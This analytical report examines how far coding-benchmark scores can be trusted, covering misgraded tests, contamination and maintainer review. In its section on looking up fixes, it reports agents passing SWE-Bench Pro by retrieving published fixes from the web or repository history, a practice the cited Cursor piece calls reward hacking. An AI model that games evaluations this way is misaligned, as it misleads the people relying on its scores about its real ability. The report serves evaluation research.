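Datacurve, the company that makes DeepSWE, estimated how often the tests in SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE give the wrong verdict. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each solution was correct. The error figures for SWE-Bench Pro were 24% for correct solutions that the tests rejected and 8.5% for wrong solutions that they accepted. For DeepSWE, they were 1.1% and 0.3%.

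VentureBeat describes the 24% as the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected. Ding and colleagues, citing Datacurve's own paper, instead write that the tests rejected a solution the judge found reasonable in 24.0% of 789 audited attempts. On their reading, the 24.0% and the 8.5% are both shares of all 789 attempts, and the judge disagreed with the tests on 32.5% of them. Their reading is more likely to be right, since they give the number of attempts behind the percentage, but readers will often see the other one.

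If the figures are shares of all attempts, you can correct a score by adding the share that the tests wrongly rejected and subtracting the share that they wrongly accepted. For example, if the tests passed 50% of attempts, the true share of correct solutions is 50 + 24 − 8.5 = 65.5%.

The other reading needs a formula. Let t be the true share of correct solutions and s the observed score. FN is the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and FP is the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The observed passes are the correct solutions that survive, t(1 − FN), plus the wrong ones that slip through, (1 − t)FP. Together that is

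s = FP + t(1 − FN − FP)

and solving for t gives

t = (s − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

With s = 0.5, FN = 0.24 and FP = 0.085, t is 0.415 / 0.675 ≈ 61.5%. The two readings are only four points apart at a score of 50%. They differ more at other scores, and neither works at high scores.

| Observed score | True share, if the figures are shares of all attempts | True share, if they are error rates |
|---|---|---|
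| 30% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| 70% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| 80.3% | impossible | 106% |

A model that scores 80.3% has failed only 19.7% of its attempts, so the tests can't have wrongly rejected 24% of them. If the figures are error rates, a perfect model would score only 76%, yet real models have scored higher. Datacurve's figures are averages over ten configurations, and they can't hold for the best models on the leaderboard.

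The formula also shows what misgrading does to the gap between two models. If both models face the same error rates, FP cancels out when we subtract one score from the other:

s₁ − s₂ = (t₁ − t₂)(1 − FN − FP)

If Datacurve's figures are error rates, the tests reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, so the measured gap between two models is 67.5% of the true gap. Models that correctly solve 60% and 40% of the tasks would score 49% and 35.5%, which reduces a 20-point gap to 13.5 points. The gap narrows because the stronger model has more correct solutions for the tests to reject, and the weaker one has more wrong solutions for them to accept. If the figures are instead shares of all attempts, the effect can be even larger. For example, if half of the audited attempts passed, the tests rejected 24 / 65.5 = 37% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5 / 34.5 = 25% of the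 wrong ones, and the measured gap would be only about 39% of the true gap. With DeepSWE's figures as error rates, it would be almost 99%.

The main reason not to correct one model's score with an average error rate is that error rates differ between models. The pylint test, for example, rejects a correct solution only if the function has the wrong name, so a model that happens to choose or remember `get_annotation` is unaffected. Correcting a score properly requires the error rates for that model on that benchmark. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) could obtain these rates only for SWE-bench Verified, and even there could estimate the wrongly rejected solutions only by simulation.

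Thirty tasks are also a small sample. The 30 attempts at a task with a bad test will mostly go wrong in the same way, so the 789 attempts tell us much less than 789 separate tasks would. The 24% is good evidence that SWE-Bench Pro had a serious problem, and it broadly agrees with OpenAI's audit, but using it to correct any particular score is little more than guessing.

### Checking the checker

Datacurve had an interest in the result, since its audit favored its own benchmark, but DeepSWE's design does avoid some of the problems described above. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks cover 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. The task writers wrote new tests instead of reusing those from a developer's pull request, so passing doesn't depend on guessing which of three bugs the original developer fixed at the same time. The tests also check what the program does, not how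 the model wrote it.

The benchmark came out in May 2026. The Machine Herald (2026) reports launch scores from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70% for GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32%. Low misgrading helps keep this spread wide, but the difficulty of the tasks matters too. By autumn, the best score on the revised version was 79.0%, according to *DeepSWE 1.1* on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Meta had reported that score for its own model, Muse Wonder Full.

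A few days after DeepSWE launched, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the most basic check on a benchmark by testing whether each reference solution passed its task's tests. This took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 solutions failed at first, but Kim found that his setup was missing a piece of software. When he fixed this and reran the tests, 109 passed and four failed, and those four failed again when he ran each one alone. He couldn't determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some software had changed since Datacurve built them.

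Four faulty tasks would be 3.5% of the benchmark. This doesn't contradict Datacurve's low error figures, because a random sample of 30 tasks has a 29% chance of containing none of the four. In June Datacurve released version 1.1, which removed unreliable tests and fixed tasks affected by changes in outside software. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) does not say whether Kim's four tasks were among them. Most scores changed by a few points. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and overtook Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%.

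SWE-Bench Pro does only slightly worse on the same check. The paper *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* used 80 tasks from the benchmark's original version, and in its 2026 check, the reference solutions passed for 75 of them. The check is worth running because it takes so little effort, but it can't find the flaws that matter most in SWE-Bench Pro. The pylint task would pass, since its reference solution contains a function called `get_annotation`.

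### What repairs did to the scores

The clearest way to learn how much the flaws matter is to fix them and retest the same models. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*. Before releasing the benchmark, its makers had reviewed the tasks with people and language models and looked for ways to cheat. Within months, there were more than 50 open defect reports from users. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents collect evidence and propose repairs, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept. They changed 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

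In 16 of the 28 tasks, the prompt and the tests didn't match. Eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory for even the reference solution to run reliably. Twelve had broken since the release because they depended on software packages or web pages that later changed. Even a good audit at launch can't catch that last problem, so benchmarks need rechecking.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model in a particular harness, on both versions. The table gives the average pass rate on seven of the repaired tasks, including the five with the largest gains.

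| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

On the first five tasks, agents often wrote valid solutions that the old tests rejected. On overfull-hbox, however, a fault in the environment left the verifier without the correct answer to compare with, so it accepted outputs that the repaired verifier rejects.

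Repairing the 28 defective tasks, 31% of the benchmark's 89, raised the average agent's overall score by about 4.2 points, calculated by adding up the changes on the repaired tasks and dividing by 89. The five tasks with the largest gains contributed 3.4 of those points. Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks and stayed the same on one. Learning that a third of a benchmark is defective is therefore not a reason to add anything close to a third to its scores.

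Adding the average gain of 4.2 points to every score would have been wrong, though, because the gains varied widely between agents. Individual scores rose by up to 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and a weak agent gains little when a task it can't solve becomes fair.

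The overall ranking hardly changed. Spearman's ρ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958. As the misgrading formula predicts, gaps between agents grew, by about 4% on average. Datacurve's figures would suggest much larger growth for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, then, the defects could erase or reverse a three-point lead but not a 20-point one.

When a test demands something that the prompt left out, either the test or the prompt can be changed, and the choice affects what the new score means. Buchanan and colleagues usually changed the test so that it accepted any correct solution. They argue that adding the requirement to the prompt gives away part of the answer. Dan and colleagues kept the tests of SWE-Bench Pro fixed and changed the prompts, because they think a weaker test would measure something else. They had an engineer write code from each new prompt without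 having seen the old prompt or the reference solution, and they did not use the prompt if that code failed the tests.

Both methods can turn an unfair task into an easy one. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Part of the rise from 80.3% comes from newer models and the removal of 89 tasks, but some clearly comes from the repairs. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired prompts. Every configuration they tried had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

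Ding and colleagues tried to remove such flaws from E2E-SWE before publishing any scores. They had language models compare each specification with its tests, ran coding agents on the tasks, and repaired whatever had caused an unfair failure. They then audited 744 attempts, one full run from each of four models. In 29 of them (3.9%), a language model attributed at least one failed test to a flaw in the task. Sixteen of those attempts would otherwise have passed, and the other 13 would still have failed because the tested model's code had also caused a test to fail.

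The four models' average pass rate was about 48%, so they failed roughly 385 of the 744 attempts. Those 16 are about 4% of the failures. If half of the attempts in Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro failed, and the 24% is a share of all attempts, the tests there were wrong about almost half of the failures. A score of 50% on E2E-SWE is therefore much better evidence that the model couldn't do the other half of the tasks than the same score on SWE-Bench Pro.

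The 4% is only an estimate. The judge was Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the four models under audit and the highest scorer on the benchmark. Ding and colleagues warn that it may have blamed a task unfairly when a requirement was scattered across a long specification. It could also have missed real flaws in the tasks. Ding and colleagues had already used the same kind of review to clean up the tasks, so flaws that such a judge tends to miss would have gone undetected both times. The audit examined only failed tests, so it can't show how many incomplete programs passed.

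## Check how many successes came from a known answer

A model can pass a sound task without solving it if it has the answer. Most benchmarks built from real repositories use bugs that developers fixed long ago, and the fixes are public. The model may have seen a fix in its training data (contamination) or may find it while working on the task (answer retrieval). Both raise the score. A tester can measure retrieval by blocking access to the published answers and running the same tasks again. Nobody can block what a model learned in training, so estimates of contamination are much less direct.

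### What models remember from training

OpenAI looked for contamination in its February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. For every task, it had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to try different ways of getting each model to reproduce them. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

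All three models reproduced reference fixes or task text for some of the tasks. Given a task's ID and a fragment of an issue about Django's login code, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the developers had added. Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the issue and the corrected line from an ID alone. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The developer's fix was to delete those lines, so the quotation shows that Opus 4.5 knew the old code but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

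OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. Memory is especially useful on broken tasks like this one.

The probes prove that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how many points this added to any score. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce. A model may also reproduce the fix for an easy bug that it would have fixed anyway, or fail to reproduce a fix but have memorized the one name it needs to pass. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so GPT-5.2 gained 6.2 points if it passed all of them from memory. The actual gain could be smaller, because it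 may have guessed some of the answers from the surrounding code, or larger, because memory may have helped it on other tasks.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by excluding the cases it judges contaminated and recomputing the scores of the top ten entries on two leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value, enough to lower a score of 80% to 70.6%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in other programming languages, they fell by up to 55.9%. Some of the drop is probably not due to memory, since models could have solved some of the excluded tasks without it. Scores on Verified fell most on tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, where a remembered answer helps most.

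Another check compares the model's code with the reference solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reasons that a model reciting solutions would produce many patches with a similarity close to 1. It reports values between 0.08 and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a model that remembered only `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself would also pass the check.

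### Looking up the fix during the test

The evidence on retrieval is stronger because testers can give the same model the same tasks and change only what it can access. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes such a test at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. In the standard harness, the model could use the internet and the project's stored history, which sometimes included the later fix. In the strict harness, Cursor removed the history and limited internet access to downloading software packages.

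| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
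| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro.

Cursor built the strict harness in response to an audit in which a language model read the records of Opus 4.8's 731 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The audit found that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The fix came from the web in 57% of all attempts and from the stored history in 9%.

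The 14.1-point drop is a better estimate of what retrieval added to Opus 4.8's score than the 63%, which is the share of its successes that used a published fix. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks without the fix, its score would have dropped from 87.1% to about 32%. It still scored 73.0%, so it probably solved around three-quarters of them on its own the second time.

Dan and colleagues found nearly the same proportion while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. A model they don't name had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked. The other 114 are worth 15.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks. Chance changes some results in both directions whenever a model repeats a benchmark. But in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking the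 leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

The strict score is a better guide to how a model will do on new bugs in a company's own code, because nobody has published fixes for them. Finding an existing fix isn't necessarily a fault, though. A programmer who learns that somebody has already repaired a bug would be foolish to repair it again, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks may be meant to test how well a model uses everything around it.

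### How much retrieval varies

The amount of retrieval depends on the model, the harness and the instructions. Jain notes that models tried it more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) also tested Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and its score fell 6.9 points, from 57.5% to 50.6%, without the later history. The drop at Cursor was less than one point. The model had opened the stored fix in only 4.7% of its attempts, so at least two of the 6.9 points must come from other information in the history or from chance. When two smaller Qwen models were instructed to inspect the history, the leak raised their scores by 17% and 21%.

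Newer models don't always retrieve more. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an open network on their 642 repaired tasks, it contacted sites that host code in 32 attempts (5%). It scored 99.4% with the network closed, so retrieval can't explain that score. Memory may have contributed, since the fixes were public before the model was trained.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it has its own benchmark, CursorBench, built from code that isn't public, and Jain's article recommends benchmarks of that kind. The strict harness may also have lowered scores by cutting the models off from ordinary documentation. But Cursor published numbers that make its own model, Composer 2.5, look bad. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it ranked ninth of the 18 model and effort combinations in the standard harness and last in the strict one.

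Other groups have found the same problem. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing the later history. None scored higher afterward, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it saw agents retrieving fixes and closed off the routes to them before running its own tests.

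Retrieval also distorts the gaps between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in Cursor's standard harness but by 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions came from access to published answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 grew from 12.4 points to 19.0 in the strict harness, because Composer relied on retrieval more than Opus did.

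Only a rerun in the same harness with the answers out of reach shows how much of a score comes from retrieval, so it would be a mistake to subtract 14 points from every SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which is below even the 73.0% that Cursor measured with the answers out of reach. Anthropic used a different harness and settings, and its score doesn't show how often the model retrieved a fix. Similarly, CAIS measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6 after closing the routes to the answers, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

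### The drop from Verified to Pro

A much-quoted comparison puts the best models at about 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 23% on SWE-Bench Pro. Those scores come from different times, so the difference can't simply be read as the effect of memorization. When SWE-Bench Pro launched in September 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, but that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 23.3% and 23.1% on Pro. Scores on Verified passed 80% later.

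The tasks in Verified and Pro differ in much more than how well models might remember them. According to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They left tasks that small out of Pro, and they included tasks in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

The test conditions also held the Pro scores down. In an early round of tests, Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2 of computation, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks and GPT-5 solved 25.9%. On their leaderboard, which allows most models 250 turns and sets no cost limit, the same two models score 42.7% and 41.8%. Looser limits therefore gave Sonnet 4 another 25 points that had nothing to do with what it remembered. The wording of the tasks matters almost as much. When Deng and colleagues removed the detailed requirements that people had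 written for each task, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

OpenAI points out that the best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 23% was the models' true success rate on code they hadn't memorized, either their ability more than tripled in that time or they began to remember or retrieve the answers. Better models, looser limits, better harnesses and retrieval may all have contributed, but we can't work out from the two percentages how much each did.

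Pro also shows some contamination. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, hoping this would keep AI companies from training on them. In February 2026 OpenAI ran its probes on Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since added footnotes about signs of memorization to their Pro scores.

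### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

Comparing a model's scores on the three sets of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro comes closer to measuring exposure. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. The held-out set, which Deng and colleagues keep secret, has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases bought from startups. The commercial code was never public, so a model should have no fix to remember or look up.

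The table's scores for the four older models come from Deng and colleagues' paper, which allowed at most 50 turns per attempt. The other three scores come from Deng and colleagues' leaderboards, as listed in September 2026 by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. Those three models ran in a harness called mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
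| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh effort) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Morph's table compares Sonnet 4's 9.1% with the 42.7% it reached with looser limits. Most of the nearly 34-point difference comes from the limits.

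Every model did worse on the commercial tasks. This could be because exposure raised the public scores or because the commercial tasks were harder, and Deng and colleagues have given both explanations. In their paper, they attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating company code, while in their announcement they treat it as evidence of how well models handle code they haven't seen. The choice of repositories alone could also produce a difference this large. Even within the public set, some models solve more than half of the tasks from one repository and less than a tenth of those from another.

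GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points on the commercial tasks, while Opus 4.6 lost 4.8. The two models had similar public scores, so they should have lost similar amounts if the commercial tasks were simply harder for everyone. The uneven losses hint that something besides difficulty contributed. But each model's commercial score has a margin of error of about six points, and one model may be better at the kinds of programs startups write. Separating exposure from difficulty would require commercial tasks that match the public ones in language, size and type of change.

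The held-out tasks are a closer match, since Deng and colleagues chose them to mirror the public set. The researchers plan to use these tasks to check for overfitting, meaning that developers have tuned their models to the 731 published tasks, but they don't publish the results. Even those results would not settle whether a model already knew the answers. Although the held-out tasks are secret, their repositories are public, so a model could have learned the fixes in training.

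### What it costs to keep answers out of reach

LiveCodeBench tests a model only on problems published after its training data ends, so the model can't have seen them in training. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* explains that the benchmark keeps adding problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. *LiveCodeBench Pro* does the same with harder contests, including the programming olympiad for school students.

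This method depends on knowing when the training data ends. Each new model also makes more of the old problems unusable. To compare two models fairly, the tester has to use problems newer than both models' training data, which may leave only a few. Solutions usually appear online soon after the contest, so the tester still has to block the model's internet access. The biggest limitation is that contest problems are short algorithmic puzzles that fit in a single file, so success on them is little evidence of how well a model works in a large codebase. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench apply the idea to repositories by continually collecting fresh GitHub issues, but they have the usual problems with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes.

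A tester can also change a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), in which models write code from medical specifications, keeps the name of a well-known clinical instrument but changes its rules. A model that works from memory will follow the old rules and fail. This method takes little work and shows directly whether the model read the instructions, but it would be much harder with a bug whose solution depends on thousands of lines of existing code.

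Private tasks give better protection, but outsiders can't inspect them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and nothing about what the tasks are or how it checked them. Outside engineers found the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks by reading them, but they couldn't find similar flaws in Expert-SWE.

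Tasks newly written for a benchmark have no published fix when it comes out, and OpenAI called for more of them in its July 2026 audit. However, they take a long time to write. FrontierCode's 150 tasks took experienced developers more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total. Some benchmarks save effort by writing new instructions for existing code changes. *SWE Atlas* does this for its refactoring tasks, in which the model reorganizes code without changing what it does. The original code remains public, so *SWE Atlas* also searched the records of each model's actions for signs that the model had retrieved it.

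Even a task written from scratch stops being new once it is published. HumanEval's handwritten exercises had been public for three years when Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) studied them alongside MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. They sorted the problems in both sets by similarity to text in the models' training data. Ganhotra reports that performance on the most and least similar problems differed by 32% to 62.5%. Part of that gap may be due to difficulty, since common exercises tend to be easy.

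## Check whether passing code would be accepted and used

A model can pass the tests on a sound task, without having seen the answer, and still write code that the project would reject. Maintainers may send a pull request back because it is hard to follow or because it breaks something the tests don't cover. FrontierCode includes such objections in its grading, but most benchmarks grade only with tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much lower scores on SWE-bench Verified would be if maintainers did the grading.

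### How METR ran the reviews

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR recruited four maintainers. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

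The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only for a side check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions.

Each patch appeared as a pull request on a private copy of the old repository. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written it, though they may have recognized some of the human fixes. The reviewers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR made the review slightly easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the reviewers not to insist on new tests.

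### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches. Since the projects had already merged all of them, METR treats the 32% they rejected as noise in the maintainers' judgment and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every reference solution passes the tests.

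Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps are enough to recover the averages behind them. Let A be the share of tasks on which a patch passes the tests and M the share on which the maintainers accept it:

A − M = 34.9

A − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 22.7% and A about 57.6%. The maintainers accepted 22.7 / 57.6 = 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. The corresponding rejection rates are 61% and 42%, and METR's headline that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches falls between them.

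The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave an adjusted gap of 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers never accept a patch they should have rejected. This calculation is the misgrading formula from the audits of SWE-Bench Pro, with a false negative rate of 32% and a false positive rate of zero. If the reviewers wrongly accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (34 − 10) / (100 − 32 − 10) = 41% of the patches were good, not 50%.

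The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because the human patches were final versions that the projects had already approved, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. A fairer human baseline would be the acceptance rate of first drafts, which METR didn't measure. METR says it isn't comparing humans and AI under equal conditions.

The size of the gap also depends on the project:

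| Project | Reviewers | Test score minus adjusted acceptance (standard error) | Yearly growth of that gap (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points (4.1) | +21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points (5.2) | +23.7 points (10.5) |

With a single reviewer for pytest, nobody can tell whether the project has unusually high standards or the reviewer does.

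### Why maintainers turned patches down

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or had other bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem is a false positive, but a rejection for poor style doesn't indicate an error in the tests, since they weren't meant to check style.

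Models with nearly equal test scores fared differently with the maintainers. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, GPT-5 on 61 and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. It was 35 minutes for Opus 4, 39 for GPT-5 and 50 for Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the tests, but 4, 2 and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the tasks in Verified don't vary enough in length to show precisely where success falls to 50%, but they show how much the choice of grader can affect claims about how long a task a model can handle.

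Many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. When METR counted as accepted every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell by about a third, from 34.9 points to 23.8.

METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems with style and project standards, and it doesn't claim to have found a fixed limit on what the models can do. All the patches came from one harness, and the reviewers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project normally runs on each pull request. An earlier and much smaller exercise, METR's *Research Update* (2025), suggests that the gap may be wider on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but METR's staff found that none of the passing patches they checked were ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed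 more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Good patches that fail the tests

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected and showed the maintainers almost none of them. If the tests often fail good patches, this makes the maintainers look stricter than they are. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%).

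This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it covered, because that share applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and one positive case in a sample of 27 is compatible with any rate up to about 19%.

The two studies also differ in what they count, since a flawed task is one that can reject a correct solution, while METR counted failed patches that a maintainer would have merged. We can estimate how many such patches to expect. METR's models failed about 42% of tasks, which would be 212 of the full 500. If all 82 flawed tasks were among them, they would make up 39% of the failures. Maintainers also accepted 39% of the patches that passed. If every patch on a flawed task was as good as those, maintainers would have accepted 0.39 × 0.39 = 15% of the failed patches, or about four of 27. The chance of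 finding one or none would then be about 7%.

The studies are therefore compatible, though METR's check is too small to be conclusive, and METR notes that it didn't choose the 31 patches at random. At an error rate of 15%, the average adjusted acceptance rate would rise from 33% to 43%, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. So flawed tests could explain a good part of METR's gap, but probably not all of it.

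### Is acceptance rising more slowly than scores?

METR also found that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers the evidence for this difference weak. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20. The result also depends heavily on which models and projects are included. With only the models that led the field at their release, the difference is 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

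*Are LLMs not getting better*, the LessWrong version of a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, goes much further with the same data, concluding that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post fitted three curves to the merge rates and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the rest. A flat line had the lowest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single step (0.0117) and a gentle upward slope (0.0129).

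The data can't support that. The square roots of the three errors are 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the flat line's typical miss was only about a point smaller than the slope's. With only five models, a simple curve often has the smallest error because there is too little data to fit a more complicated one reliably. Commenters on LessWrong also objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear improvement.

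As of mid-November 2026, METR's list of *Notes* includes no follow-up with newer models. Newer models may well write tidier code, so it would be wrong to multiply the 58% from METR's study by the 95.5% that Claude Mythos 5 scored on SWE-bench Verified. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared 13 current models and found that more capable models write more maintainable and secure code, but not code that runs faster. Even so, on SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real repositories, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

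A maintainer's approval isn't proof of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the program slower.

### More code, but how much more software?

One way to check whether a score reflects useful ability is to see whether developers with high-scoring models finish more work. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, at a time when the best models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. But two large studies from 2026 found substantial gains.

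*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times. Part of that increase affected everyone, whether or not they used AI. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times. They found no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

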